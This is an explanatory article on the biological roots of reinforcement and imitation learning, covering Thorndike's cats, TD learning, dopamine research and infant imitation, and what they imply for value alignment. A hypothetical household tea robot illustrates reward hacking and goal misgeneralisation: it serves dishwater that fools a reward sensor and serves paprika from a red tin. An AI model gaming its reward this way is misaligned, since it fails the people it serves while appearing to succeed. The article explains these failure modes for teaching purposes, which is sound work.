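# Biological inspiration in imitation learning and reinforcement learning, and its limits for value alignment

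## What did machine learning take from the study of animals and children?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more numerical reward over time. In imitation learning, a machine learns from examples of another agent's behaviour. Both have counterparts in nature. A dog learns that sitting brings a biscuit, and a toddler holds a toy phone to one ear because adults do. In the standard RL textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), Sutton and Barto write that biological learning systems inspired many of RL's core algorithms, and that RL is the form of machine learning closest to the way people and animals learn.

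Developers now use both imitation learning and reinforcement learning to train AI systems, including language models, which gives the old comparison with animals and children a new use. Humans are the only known learners that reliably end up with something like human values, so one approach to alignment would be to find out how they do it and copy the method. Whether that could work depends partly on what machine learning has taken from biology so far, which is a fairly small number of ideas, some of them taken quite loosely.

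### Cats in boxes

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike began shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes and timing how long they took to get out. He described the work in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). A typical box had bars across the front, with food in view outside. In the simplest one, a cat could open the door by pulling a loop of wire.

A cat new to the box squeezed at the gaps and clawed and bit at the bars for eight or ten minutes, paying little attention to the food. Eventually a paw caught the loop. Thorndike let the cat eat, then put it back and timed it again. Cat 12 took 160 seconds on its first trial and 30, 90 and 60 on the next three. It took 11 seconds on the tenth trial, and 6, 6 and 7 on the last three of its 24 trials.

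Thorndike saw no reasoning in this. He thought the useless movements were gradually "stamped out" and the useful one "stamped in" by the pleasure that followed it. One of his boxes supports this account. It had no latch for the cat to work, and Thorndike opened it whenever the cat licked itself. Cats learned to start licking as soon as he put them in. Licking has no mechanical connection to the door, so the cats had no mechanism to understand, and success alone seems to have been enough for them to learn.

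Thorndike drew the *law of effect* from such results. When an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, other things being equal, a response accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with that situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. So that "satisfaction" could not be reinterpreted to fit the theory, Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behavior, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. He thought an observer could find out what satisfies a given animal only by watching it.

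In this scheme, learning depends heavily on how soon the reward follows the action. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button if the door opened one second later, and almost certainly never to learn it if the door opened five hundred seconds later. This makes it hard to explain long chains of behaviour by reward, and learning from delayed rewards later became one of RL's central technical problems.

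Thorndike thought the law of effect, together with a law of exercise by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, could account for all learning, including how a child learns to talk. Few would go that far today. Sutton and Barto note that the law of effect has been controversial among learning theorists and that Thorndike himself revised it, in part because reward and punishment turned out to differ in their effects. But they also count it, in one form or another, as a widely accepted principle behind much behaviour. It was the first piece of animal psychology that machine learning borrowed.

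### From a pleasure-pain machine to the hedonistic neuron

The borrowing began before there was a suitable computer to test the ideas. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory, in which he suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an unorganised machine and discussed how rewards and punishments might organise such a machine. In his design for a "pleasure-pain system", when the machine reached a configuration with no settled action, it picked one at random and recorded the choice as tentative. A pain signal cancelled all the tentative entries, while a pleasure signal made them all permanent.

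This is a crude version of the law of effect. Thorndike's connections grew stronger or weaker by degrees, while Turing's were either made permanent or erased. A single pleasure signal would also make permanent every tentative choice the machine had made, including those that had not helped bring about the reward. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, later called this difficulty the credit-assignment problem, a name still used for the problem of working out which decisions in a long series deserve credit for its success.

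In 1950 Turing proposed writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult mind. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. This was more a hope about what would be easy to program than a finding about children. Thorndike's cats don't fit the notebook picture well, because they began with many inherited behaviours, such as squeezing, clawing and biting, and success only selected among them. Turing thought reward and punishment could be at best a part of teaching, because a pupil taught only that way can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. He also wanted an "unemotional" channel, such as a language for giving the machine orders.

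A few inventors then built machines that learned by trial and error. The mathematician Claude Shannon demonstrated a maze-running mechanical mouse, Theseus, in 1952, although its memory was in the maze, which had magnets and relays under its floor. Soon afterwards, this line of research nearly ended. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a memoir of forty years in the field, attributes this partly to confusion among researchers, who still talked about trial and error but built systems that used what is now called supervised learning. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer, and the learner reduces the difference between its own output and that answer. In trial-and-error learning, the learner gets only an evaluation and has to find a better action by trying others. Barto compares the evaluation to a film critic's score, which may reflect general dissatisfaction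 without any idea of how the film should have gone.

A. Harry Klopf, a US Air Force scientist who had trained in neurophysiology, did the most to revive the older idea. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) proposed that each neuron is a hedonist. It treats excitation from other neurons as reward and inhibition as punishment, and it adjusts the strengths of its own connections by a version of the law of effect. Klopf contrasted this theory with the then dominant view that living systems mainly seek equilibrium.

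In 1977 the Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to test Klopf's theory. The project hired Andrew Barto, who had just finished a doctorate in computer science. Richard Sutton joined soon after as a graduate student. He had studied psychology at Stanford and had written to Klopf after finding his work in the library. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with the two men after they won the 2024 Turing Award, Barto calls the theory "a kind of a crazy idea", since most people then thought of neurons as logic gates.

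In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Barto recalls that he and Sutton were struck by something more general than Klopf's claim about neurons. This was the idea that a learner could try to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, and that whatever supplied the rewards need not know the right behaviour. The project that launched modern RL thus began with a bold theory of the brain and took from it an abstract principle that applies to any learner, whether or not it has neurons.

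Machine learning also took from animal psychology the important idea that a stimulus which regularly precedes food comes to act as a reward itself. Sutton and Barto built on this idea in temporal-difference (TD) learning, an RL method that updates each prediction of reward from the next prediction, without waiting for the final outcome. Neuroscientists later found a signal in the brain that looks much like this kind of update. TD learning also has roots outside psychology. In 1959 the computer scientist Arthur Samuel had already used a similar method in a program that played draughts, and his inspiration seems to have come from Shannon's ideas about computer chess, with no reference to animals.

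RL has a second origin, which has nothing to do with biology. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman and others extended a nineteenth-century theory by Hamilton and Jacobi to work on optimal control, the problem of designing a controller that keeps some measure of a system's behaviour as high or as low as possible over time. Their methods normally needed a complete description of the system in advance, so most involved no learning. But Bellman provided the mathematical framework in which researchers now state RL problems, and the idea of computing how good each state is in the long run. The two traditions fully merged only in 1989, with the work of Chris Watkins. Much of what sounds psychological in RL is therefore engineering described in terms that psychology also uses.

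### A robot learns to make tea

Suppose a household robot is learning to make tea. The *agent* is the part that takes in the situation and chooses what to do. Sutton and Barto allow the agent to be just one component of the robot, in which case the arm and the battery belong to its environment, along with the kitchen. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, such as carrying the kettle to the tap when the kettle is empty. The *reward function* assigns a score to what happens. A programmer might award ten points when somebody receives a drinkable cup of tea, take away five for a broken cup, and give nothing for anything else. In an animal, some part of the brain has to assign the scores.

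Filling the kettle earns no points under that scheme, but a robot with some experience should rate a full kettle above an empty one, because tea tends to follow. This learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation is called the robot's *value function*. Sutton and Barto liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of how well things stand. The estimate gets the learner past Thorndike's five-hundred-second door, since a step can now count as progress long before any reward arrives. "Value" here means a forecast of reward and has no connection with what a person cares about or thinks right, so a robot with a flawless value function could still have appalling values.

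The robot could also skip most of the trial and error and learn from people. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behavioural cloning*, uses many recordings of a person making tea to train a model to output the action the person took in each situation. This copies the movements but not the reasons for them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover the reasons by inferring the reward function that would explain the behaviour. If the person waits four minutes before taking out the bag, and goes back to the fridge when the milk is missing, perhaps they want strong tea with milk. A robot that has inferred this goal can pursue it in a kitchen with a different kettle, where the recorded movements would not work.

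If the robot takes its instructions through a language model, that model will first have gone through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict text written mostly by people. Such text includes recipes, arguments about when to add the milk, and complaints about weak tea, so the model learns a lot about tea without making any. Finally, in *learning from human feedback*, people judge what the system does, for example by tasting two cups and saying which is better. Developers commonly train a second model to predict such judgments and use its predictions as the reward function for RL.

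In the Communications of the ACM interview, Sutton sharply divides this list into systems that learn from human data and systems that learn from experience. He puts language models in the first group, as mimics with no goals of their own. He also grants that developers use RL as a tool inside language models, so many current systems belong to both groups. The distinction is still useful for questions about values, because a system can pick up human preferences from human data or from experience, and may hold them differently depending on which.

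*Value alignment* means making an AI system's learned aims and conduct match what people intend or value. For the robot, this includes making the tea and meeting many requirements nobody thought to mention, such as not scalding the cat. Alignment can fail in two standard ways. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. If a sensor awards points whenever it detects a full cup of warm brown liquid, the robot may learn to serve dishwater. *Goal misgeneralisation* is learning an aim that fits the training rewards but differs from the intended aim in new situations. If the tea in the training kitchen always came out of a red tin, the robot may learn to serve whatever is in the red tin, even in a house where that tin holds paprika. Unlike the dishwater, which results from a faulty score, this mistake can occur when the score is correct, because making tea in the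 training kitchen always involved using the red tin.

### Three questions for any comparison

People on all sides of the debate about value alignment often argue from biology. Some say machines can learn to be kind because children do, while others say machines will chase their reward because addicts do. These arguments are easier to assess when they are divided into three separate questions, which may have different answers.

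Similar behaviour in two learners is weak evidence that they learned by the same rule. Thorndike's cats and Turing's design both repeat actions that were followed by pleasure, but the cats change gradually and Turing's design changes all at once. A machine may also share with an animal the general principle of learning from reward but differ in how it adjusts its connections. Most modern neural networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to correct every connection in the network. Barto says in the interview that he does not think many people find it very plausible as biology.

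The cat's reward and the tea robot's come from different sources. Thorndike decided which movement would open the door, but not what a cat finds satisfying. The cat's hunger and dislike of confinement were innate. The tea robot has no innate drives, and every point it earns comes from a programmer's rule or a person's verdict. The animal's arrangement isn't necessarily better. Thorndike pointed out that overeating and drunkenness are among the most potent satisfiers for humans, and that what satisfies an animal only roughly matches what is good for it.

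Are the learner's circumstances similar? These include what the learner starts out with, its body, who is around it, how many attempts it gets and how much it can do to the people teaching it. Small differences can matter even within one species. Thorndike's oldest cat, at about eighteen months, hardly struggled in the boxes, so it did little that success could reinforce. He had to let it out and feed it several times before it would try to escape. A child learns over years, in a body that gets hurt, among people who answer back and whom it cannot overpower. By the time a language model is trained on feedback, it has learned from more text than any person could read.

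## How closely does the brain follow reinforcement learning?

Under Thorndike's law of effect, animals learn to link events that happen close together, but in the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that closeness in time is not enough. He repeatedly gave rats a signal, such as a light, followed by an electric shock, until they had nothing more to learn about the signal. He then added a tone to the light and gave the same shock after the two together. When he later played the tone alone, the rats showed almost no fear of it, although a shock had followed it several times. Rats that had received the light and tone together from the start did fear the tone.

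Kamin called this effect *blocking*. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits it with ruling out the idea that events become linked merely because they occur close together. The light already predicted the shock, so the shock was no surprise, and the rats learned nothing new from it. Most modern theories of learning from reward start from the idea that learning depends on surprise, but they disagree about what counts as a surprise and how the brain works it out.

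### Why the tone teaches nothing

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a rule. Each cue has a strength, V, which says how much of the outcome the animal expects when the cue appears. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by the same formula:

change in V = learning rate × (outcome − sum of V for all cues present)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose the outcome is food worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. A light that comes before the food starts with V = 0. The first error is 1, so V rises to 0.5. The second error is 0.5, so V rises to 0.75. After many trials, V is very close to 1. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light. The light's V is 1 and the tone's is 0, so the total prediction is 1, which equals the value of the food. The error is therefore 0, and the tone's V stays at 0 however often the experimenter repeats the pairing.

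An untrained rat that gets the light and tone together has an error of 1 on its first trial, so each cue gains 0.5. The rule also implies that a bigger meal should restore learning in the trained rat. If the food is suddenly worth 2, the error is 1 and the tone gains 0.5. Experimenters have confirmed this effect, which they call *unblocking*. But Dudhabhate and Costa note that changing the sensory properties of the food can also unblock learning. This is hard to explain with the rule, because swapping one food for another of equal worth leaves the error at 0. Animals seem to predict which reward they will get as well as how much it will be worth.

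The rule has no clock, either. It treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot say when an animal should expect the food, or why a cue that merely predicts another cue becomes attractive. TD learning deals with both problems by computing an error at every moment:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward that arrives, V(now) is the value of the current situation, and V(next) is the value of the next one. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner multiplies the error by its learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

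Suppose a monkey sees a cue, waits through a delay, and then gets juice worth 1. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and γ be 1, with every value starting at 0. On the first trial, the cue and the delay are both worth 0, so moving from one to the other produces no error and V(cue) stays at 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(delay) becomes 0.5. On the second trial, the monkey moves from a cue worth 0 to a delay worth 0.5. The error is 0.5, so V(cue) becomes 0.25 before the juice arrives. When it does, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so V(delay) rises to 0.75.

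| Trial | Error between cue and delay | V(cue) after the trial | Error at the juice | V(delay) after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.6875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

Value spreads backwards from the juice, one step at a time. After many trials both values are close to 1 and the juice causes no error. The error now occurs when the cue appears, because the monkey cannot predict the cue and its expected reward jumps from about 0 to 1. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

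### The signal in the midbrain

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that some neurons in the monkey midbrain fire in almost this pattern. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between other neurons change. They fired more when a reward, or a cue predicting one, came unexpectedly. They fired at their usual rate for a fully expected reward, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. The match was remarkable because Sutton and Barto had designed TD learning without knowing about these recordings. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fitted the pattern, so a sizeable minority did not.

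Later recordings in monkeys, cited in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, showed that the activity matches the TD error in size as well as direction. But a signal can match the error without causing learning. To test whether dopamine does cause it, Steinberg and colleagues returned to blocking in 2013. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that researchers can switch them on or off with a laser. If dopamine carries the error, a burst of it during an expected reward should have the same effect as an unexpected reward. Their rats did learn about the added cue, which blocking would normally have prevented. Other researchers have briefly inhibited dopamine neurons to imitate a disappointing outcome.

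These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can drive learning, but weaker evidence that the brain runs the full TD algorithm. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly conforms to a simple TD model in tasks that the model can solve, and departs from it when animals do something more complicated. Dopamine neurons also differ by where they project, and the clearest error signals come from those that reach the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Even there, the match with TD varies. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) describes mice whose dopamine response to reward did not fall significantly over 800 trials, although their response to the cue rose steadily, whereas in the table above the error at the juice shrinks as the cue gains value.

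### Looking forwards or looking back

TD learning starts from a cue and predicts what will follow. An animal could also wait until something good happens and then search its memory for what came before. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that dopamine supports this retrospective kind of learning.

Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 10 of the rings, and food never comes without the bell. The forward probability, that food follows the bell, is only 10%, while the backward probability, that the bell came before the food, is 100%. An animal that stores the backward probability can calculate the forward one with Bayes' rule, by multiplying it by the ratio of rewards to cues: 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. In the model that Jeong and colleagues built on this idea, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal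 to learn its cause. In simulations, the model also reproduces blocking, unblocking and the main dopamine findings, so the classic experiments don't distinguish it from TD learning.

The team therefore ran eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, eight mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. TD learning implies that the dopamine response should start high and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the response grew in all eight mice. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth is hard to explain as the mice gradually learning that sugar is good.

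Another test used two cues in a row before the sugar. The researchers suppressed the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. In the monkey example, this would be like removing the error that raises V(delay), without which V(cue) could not rise either. TD learning therefore implied that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned the task. The researchers also did not see dopamine activity move gradually back from the reward towards the cue, but Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in another 2022 experiment.

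The TD formula does not specify which situations, or *states*, an animal distinguishes, so a theorist can change its predictions by choosing different states. Jeong and colleagues concede that this freedom weakens their case, but they argue that it also makes TD theories of the brain unfalsifiable unless someone commits to the states in advance.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment in which the choice of states matters a great deal. They taught 30 mice that one odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. Odour A appeared on 40% of trials, and on another 40% nothing happened. The researchers then gave some of the mice water without warning on most of those empty trials. Other mice got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, came before it.

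Out of every 100 trials, odour A came before about 30 rewards, and the extra trials brought about 30 more. Odour A thus preceded half of all rewards in both groups, so an animal that only looked back from rewards to what preceded them should have responded to it the same way in either group. But mice that got the extra water unannounced licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In mice whose extra water was announced, licking hardly changed and the dopamine response fell by much less. Qian and colleagues ran the retrospective model with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none of them produced this pattern.

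TD learning can explain the result by the value of waiting before the odour. When free water may arrive at any moment, waiting is worth more, so odour A improves the mouse's prospects by less. For example, if odour A is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.1, the odour raises the value by 0.6. If waiting becomes worth 0.3, the odour raises it by 0.4. When odour C announces the extra water, the mouse has little reason to expect water until it smells something, so waiting is worth less than when the water comes unannounced.

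This works only if the model has suitable states for the wait between trials. A TD model with no states for that time failed, and so did one with a perfect clock. The best hand-built model assumed that a mouse is unsure whether the next trial is still some way off or about to begin. Jeong and colleagues had complained about the freedom to choose such states. But Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks on only odours, rewards and TD errors, and the networks developed similar states without anyone specifying them. The training method was not biologically realistic, but the result shows that a learner could find such states for itself.

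Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) continued the argument in a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They suggest that the mice treated odours A and C as similar because both came before water, so announced water did less to weaken what the mice had learned about A. This repairs the retrospective model by adding an assumption after the fact, which makes the two sides look similarly flexible.

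The preprint's new experiments are harder to dismiss. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. Some mice then heard tone A with no sugar for five daily sessions, until they stopped licking. In later sessions they heard only tone B, still followed by sugar half the time. When the researchers brought sugar back after tone A, these mice relearned it slowly, while mice that had skipped the B-only sessions relearned it within a few trials. Rewards that came days after the last tone A had apparently weakened the memory of tone A. That makes sense if each reward prompts the brain to check what came before it. In a simple TD model, nothing would change V(A) on a day when the mouse never hears tone A. Neural networks of the kind Qian and colleagues used also failed to reproduce a related difference in relearning between groups of mice.

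### Ten times fewer lessons

The time between rewards is another problem for standard TD learning. In the juice example, the learning rate was fixed at 0.5, so more trials always meant more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* by training two groups of mice for about an hour a day. Both groups heard a quarter-second tone shortly before getting sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and the other had six with 600 seconds between them.

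The first group took 94 trials on average to show that it had learned, and the second took 8.8. Each trial taught the second group about ten times as much, so the two groups needed the same total training time. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second, a similar ratio. Learning per trial was also proportional to the gap between trials in groups with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds. This did not hold for gaps of an hour, where the mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

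Students know that cramming works badly, so some benefit from spacing was expected, but it was surprising that nine out of every ten trials appeared to add nothing. Burke and colleagues checked several more ordinary explanations. Mice with 60-second gaps learned just as slowly when they had only six trials a day, so the slow learning was not just due to fullness or tiredness. Keeping mice in the apparatus for 55 minutes after their last trial did not help them much either. Mice with 600-second gaps still learned quickly when the researchers played distracting tones during the gaps.

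The retrospective model implies the proportional rule because it updates its memory of what precedes a reward only when a reward arrives. When rewards are rare, each one must produce more learning to cover the same stretch of experience. A standard TD model, even one with states for the time between trials, did not reproduce the pattern. When the researchers scaled its learning rate by hand, it fitted the behaviour approximately, but it still needed more training time when trials were further apart. The result is compatible with learning from prediction errors, but it shows that something outside the TD formula sets how much an animal learns from each error. Programmers usually choose this learning rate themselves.

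### A circuit that subtracts

The strongest recent support for TD learning comes from the brain's wiring. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, studied the loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens. When they replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, the dopamine neurons gradually developed activity patterns resembling TD errors. They then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice, and the dopamine neurons fired according to the TD error of whatever pattern the researchers applied.

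A signal from the D1 neurons first excites the dopamine neurons and shortly afterwards inhibits them. At any moment, the dopamine neurons receive the current signal minus the one just before it, which is the V(next) − V(now) in the formula. The balance between excitation and inhibition would set γ, which determines how much a delayed reward is worth to the animal.

Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, collected reactions from both camps. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the retrospective model, said the finding does not totally rule it out, because that model also has to compare the present with the recent past. Kauê Costa noted that the researchers had measured the mice's facial expressions but had not shown that the stimulation changes the mice's choices. The circuit makes it much more likely that the brain computes something like a TD error, but it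 doesn't explain the odd results about spacing and relearning, which concern what the brain does with such a signal.

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine is mainly about learning. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) used sensors to measure how hard mice pushed forwards and backwards while their heads were held still. A mouse that expects a large reward also moves more vigorously. Once the researchers accounted for force and licking, they found that prediction errors explained nothing more about dopamine activity, including its responses to larger, less likely or missing rewards. Changing dopamine activity immediately altered the mice's movements but did not affect their learning.

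Recordings of dopamine carry a serious risk of mistaking movement signals for learning signals, since almost any measure of expectation in a mouse is also a measure of movement. Movement is a weaker explanation for the unblocking experiment, where the rats showed what they had learned in later tests, without the laser stimulating their dopamine neurons. Dopamine could easily contribute to both movement and learning. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that short bursts of dopamine drive an animal's response to a cue as well as teaching it the cue's value.

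In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This is puzzling if dopamine signals prediction errors, because a well-trained TD learner should have none left at that stage. One possible explanation is that value rises more and more steeply near the goal, so the difference in value between one moment and the next would keep growing.

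A dual-process account explains these ramps by giving the brain two estimates of value. One is a stored TD value that changes slowly. The other is a value the brain quickly infers from a mental map of where the reward is. The error is a mixture of both estimates for the next place minus the stored value for the present place. Say the next place has an inferred value of 0.8 and a stored value of 0.4, which average to 0.6, and the present place has a stored value of 0.3. The error is then 0.3, even though the animal knows where it is going. The gap between the estimates is largest near the goal, so the error climbs as the animal gets closer. This climb should disappear as the stored values approach the inferred ones, and dopamine ramps in mice do fade with long training and return when the reward moves.

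### Learning that reward does not explain

The idea of a mental map is much older than the recordings. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end, and the rats showed little improvement. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food in the goal box, and within a day or two the rats were making about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. They had learned the layout without reward and used it once there was food to reach. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. A TD learner that starts with every value at 0 would learn nothing in those first ten days, because without reward every prediction error is 0.

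Some RL systems can account for this because they also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan. But dopamine may not be limited to reward-based learning, as it is in the textbook account. Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events went together. The rats associated the earlier cues with the events that followed, even when those events had no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. This would also help explain why a change of flavour can unblock learning.

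A rat's evolutionary history also affects what it learns. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. Radiation or a toxin later made some of the rats ill, while others got an electric shock to the feet. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

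The original Rescorla-Wagner rule has one learning rate for the cue and one for the outcome, and multiplies the two. No choice of rates gives Garcia and Koelling's result, because the taste would have to be easier to learn about than the noise in one group and harder in the other. The rats seem to have started with a strong assumption about what kinds of things cause illness. Taste aversions can also form when illness follows the taste by hours, whereas Thorndike thought a cat could learn only across a delay of a few seconds. A programmer could build in both features, but they are not part of the TD formula.

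Animals can learn a rewarded action and then get worse at it. Keller and Marian Breland had studied with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and trained animals commercially for advertisements and shows. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon that had to drop coins into a box to earn food. It managed with one coin, but with two it delayed its food by spending minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go, much as a raccoon handles food it is washing. Pigs that had learned to carry wooden coins to a bank began to drop them, root at them and toss them in the air, which also delayed their food.

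The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. The law of effect implies that behaviour which postpones food should die out, but here it grew stronger with practice. The coins had probably come to predict food so well that the animals started treating them as food. In TD terms, the animals may have learned V correctly and then responded to it with an inherited habit, even though a different action would have brought more reward.

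### The reward itself

Even if neuroscientists settled every one of these disputes in favour of TD learning, they would know how a brain learns V from r but not what determines r. In the juice example, r was 1 because a thirsty monkey likes juice. If one learner instead received an r of 1 when it saw a friend smile, and another when it saw a stranger cry, every number in the table would stay the same.

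Campbell and colleagues found this indifference in a biological circuit. When they replaced the water with a laser, the same kind of error signal developed. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist who admired the experiment, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Most experimenters avoid the question by giving animals sugar, or water when they are thirsty, and AI researchers have also given it much less attention than learning rules. The question is harder to avoid outside the laboratory. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) studied young zebra finches practising their song. The birds get no food for singing well, so some part of their own brain has to judge the song.

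A shared learning rule is therefore a poor reason for either hope or alarm about value alignment. People learn by reinforcement and mostly turn out decent, but that depends on whatever makes decency rewarding to them, which a machine trained by reinforcement may lack. The rat and raccoon examples suggest that even copying the human reward function might not be enough. A designer who wanted a machine to acquire values as people do might also have to copy what people are born ready to notice and some of what they do regardless of reward.

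## Do animals and children learn by imitation?

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that children start out by imitating the people around them. Sutton disagreed, saying that he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes around without being shown how. He said that an infant may want to make a sound it has heard, but it has no example of the actions that would produce it. According to Sutton, psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He also denied that supervised learning happens anywhere in nature. He described school as a human exception and said that squirrels learn all about the world without school.

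In response, Patel cited Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how skills pass from one generation to the next. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work out all of them alone, so on Henrich's account the young have to copy their elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton agreed, but called this copying "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

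The two men agree that people copy each other but disagree about how much this matters. The evidence is easier to judge if we separate imitation from emulation. Psychologists usually reserve *imitation* for copying the form of an action. In *emulation*, the observer learns what result is possible and then achieves it in their own way. Suppose a girl sees her father loosen a jar lid by tapping it with a spoon. She imitates him if she taps it too, and emulates him if she opens the jar by holding it under the hot tap.

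### Cats that watched and learned nothing

Thorndike looked hard for imitation in his animals. He built a box with two compartments separated by a wire screen. In the larger one, an experienced cat pulled a string, walked out through the door and ate some fish, while an untrained cat watched from the smaller one. Thorndike then put the watcher in the larger compartment by itself. One cat certainly saw 33 escapes, and possibly 68 more, but never pulled the string, even when he left it there for half an hour. Some of the other watchers did get out, but most of them took long and irregular times, as they would if they had hit the string by accident. Two dogs each saw a third dog open a pen at least 70 times by jumping up and biting a cord. When their turn came, they jumped, pawed and bit, but never at the cord.

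He also tried something closer to supervised learning. He took hold of an animal's paw, moved it to open the door, and then let the animal out to eat. One cat went through this 141 times with a thumb latch and still could not open the door alone. The procedure gave the cat the correct movements of its own limbs, information it could never get by watching. The cat's failure to learn from this is good evidence for Sutton's view, at least in cats.

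Thorndike's results do not cover every animal. He assumed that primates imitate but could not check, because the monkey he bought was still too wild to test after two months. Researchers have since reported imitation in pigeons, quail, parrots and dogs, although the parrots and dogs had lived closely with people. The best of these studies use a *two-action test*, in which some animals see a task done one way and the rest see it done another. If each group tends to use the method it saw, the animals have learned more than just to investigate the object.

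### Tongues and newborns

To imitate an adult sticking out their tongue, a baby has to match the sight of the adult's tongue to the feeling of its own, which it can't see. This is the *correspondence problem*, and for most of the twentieth century psychologists thought infants needed most of a year to solve it for faces.

Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that infants two or three weeks old could already imitate adults. In their first experiment, an adult showed six infants aged 12 to 17 days four gestures: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers in sequence. Judges who did not know which gesture an infant had seen watched the recordings and ranked the four gestures by how likely the infant seemed to be copying each one. They ranked each gesture higher when the adult had shown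 it than when the adult had shown a different one.

In the second experiment, 12 infants aged 16 to 21 days sucked a dummy while an adult demonstrated the gestures, so that the adult could not adjust them to the baby's movements. After the adult removed the dummy, the infants stuck out their tongues more if the adult had done so, and opened their mouths more if the adult had done that. Meltzoff and Moore had not told the parents the purpose of the study, because parents in earlier work had practised the gestures at home so that their babies would do well. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that humans are born with a common code for actions they see and actions they feel.

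The result became a foundation for theories of social development, but later evidence challenged it. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) recruited 106 infants and tested them at one, three, six and nine weeks. Each time, they showed the infants eleven displays, including faces, hand movements, sounds and two objects, one of which was a spoon poking out of a tube. They could therefore compare each gesture with ten other displays, while earlier studies often had only one comparison. Over the four sessions, the infants did not produce any gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing all the others.

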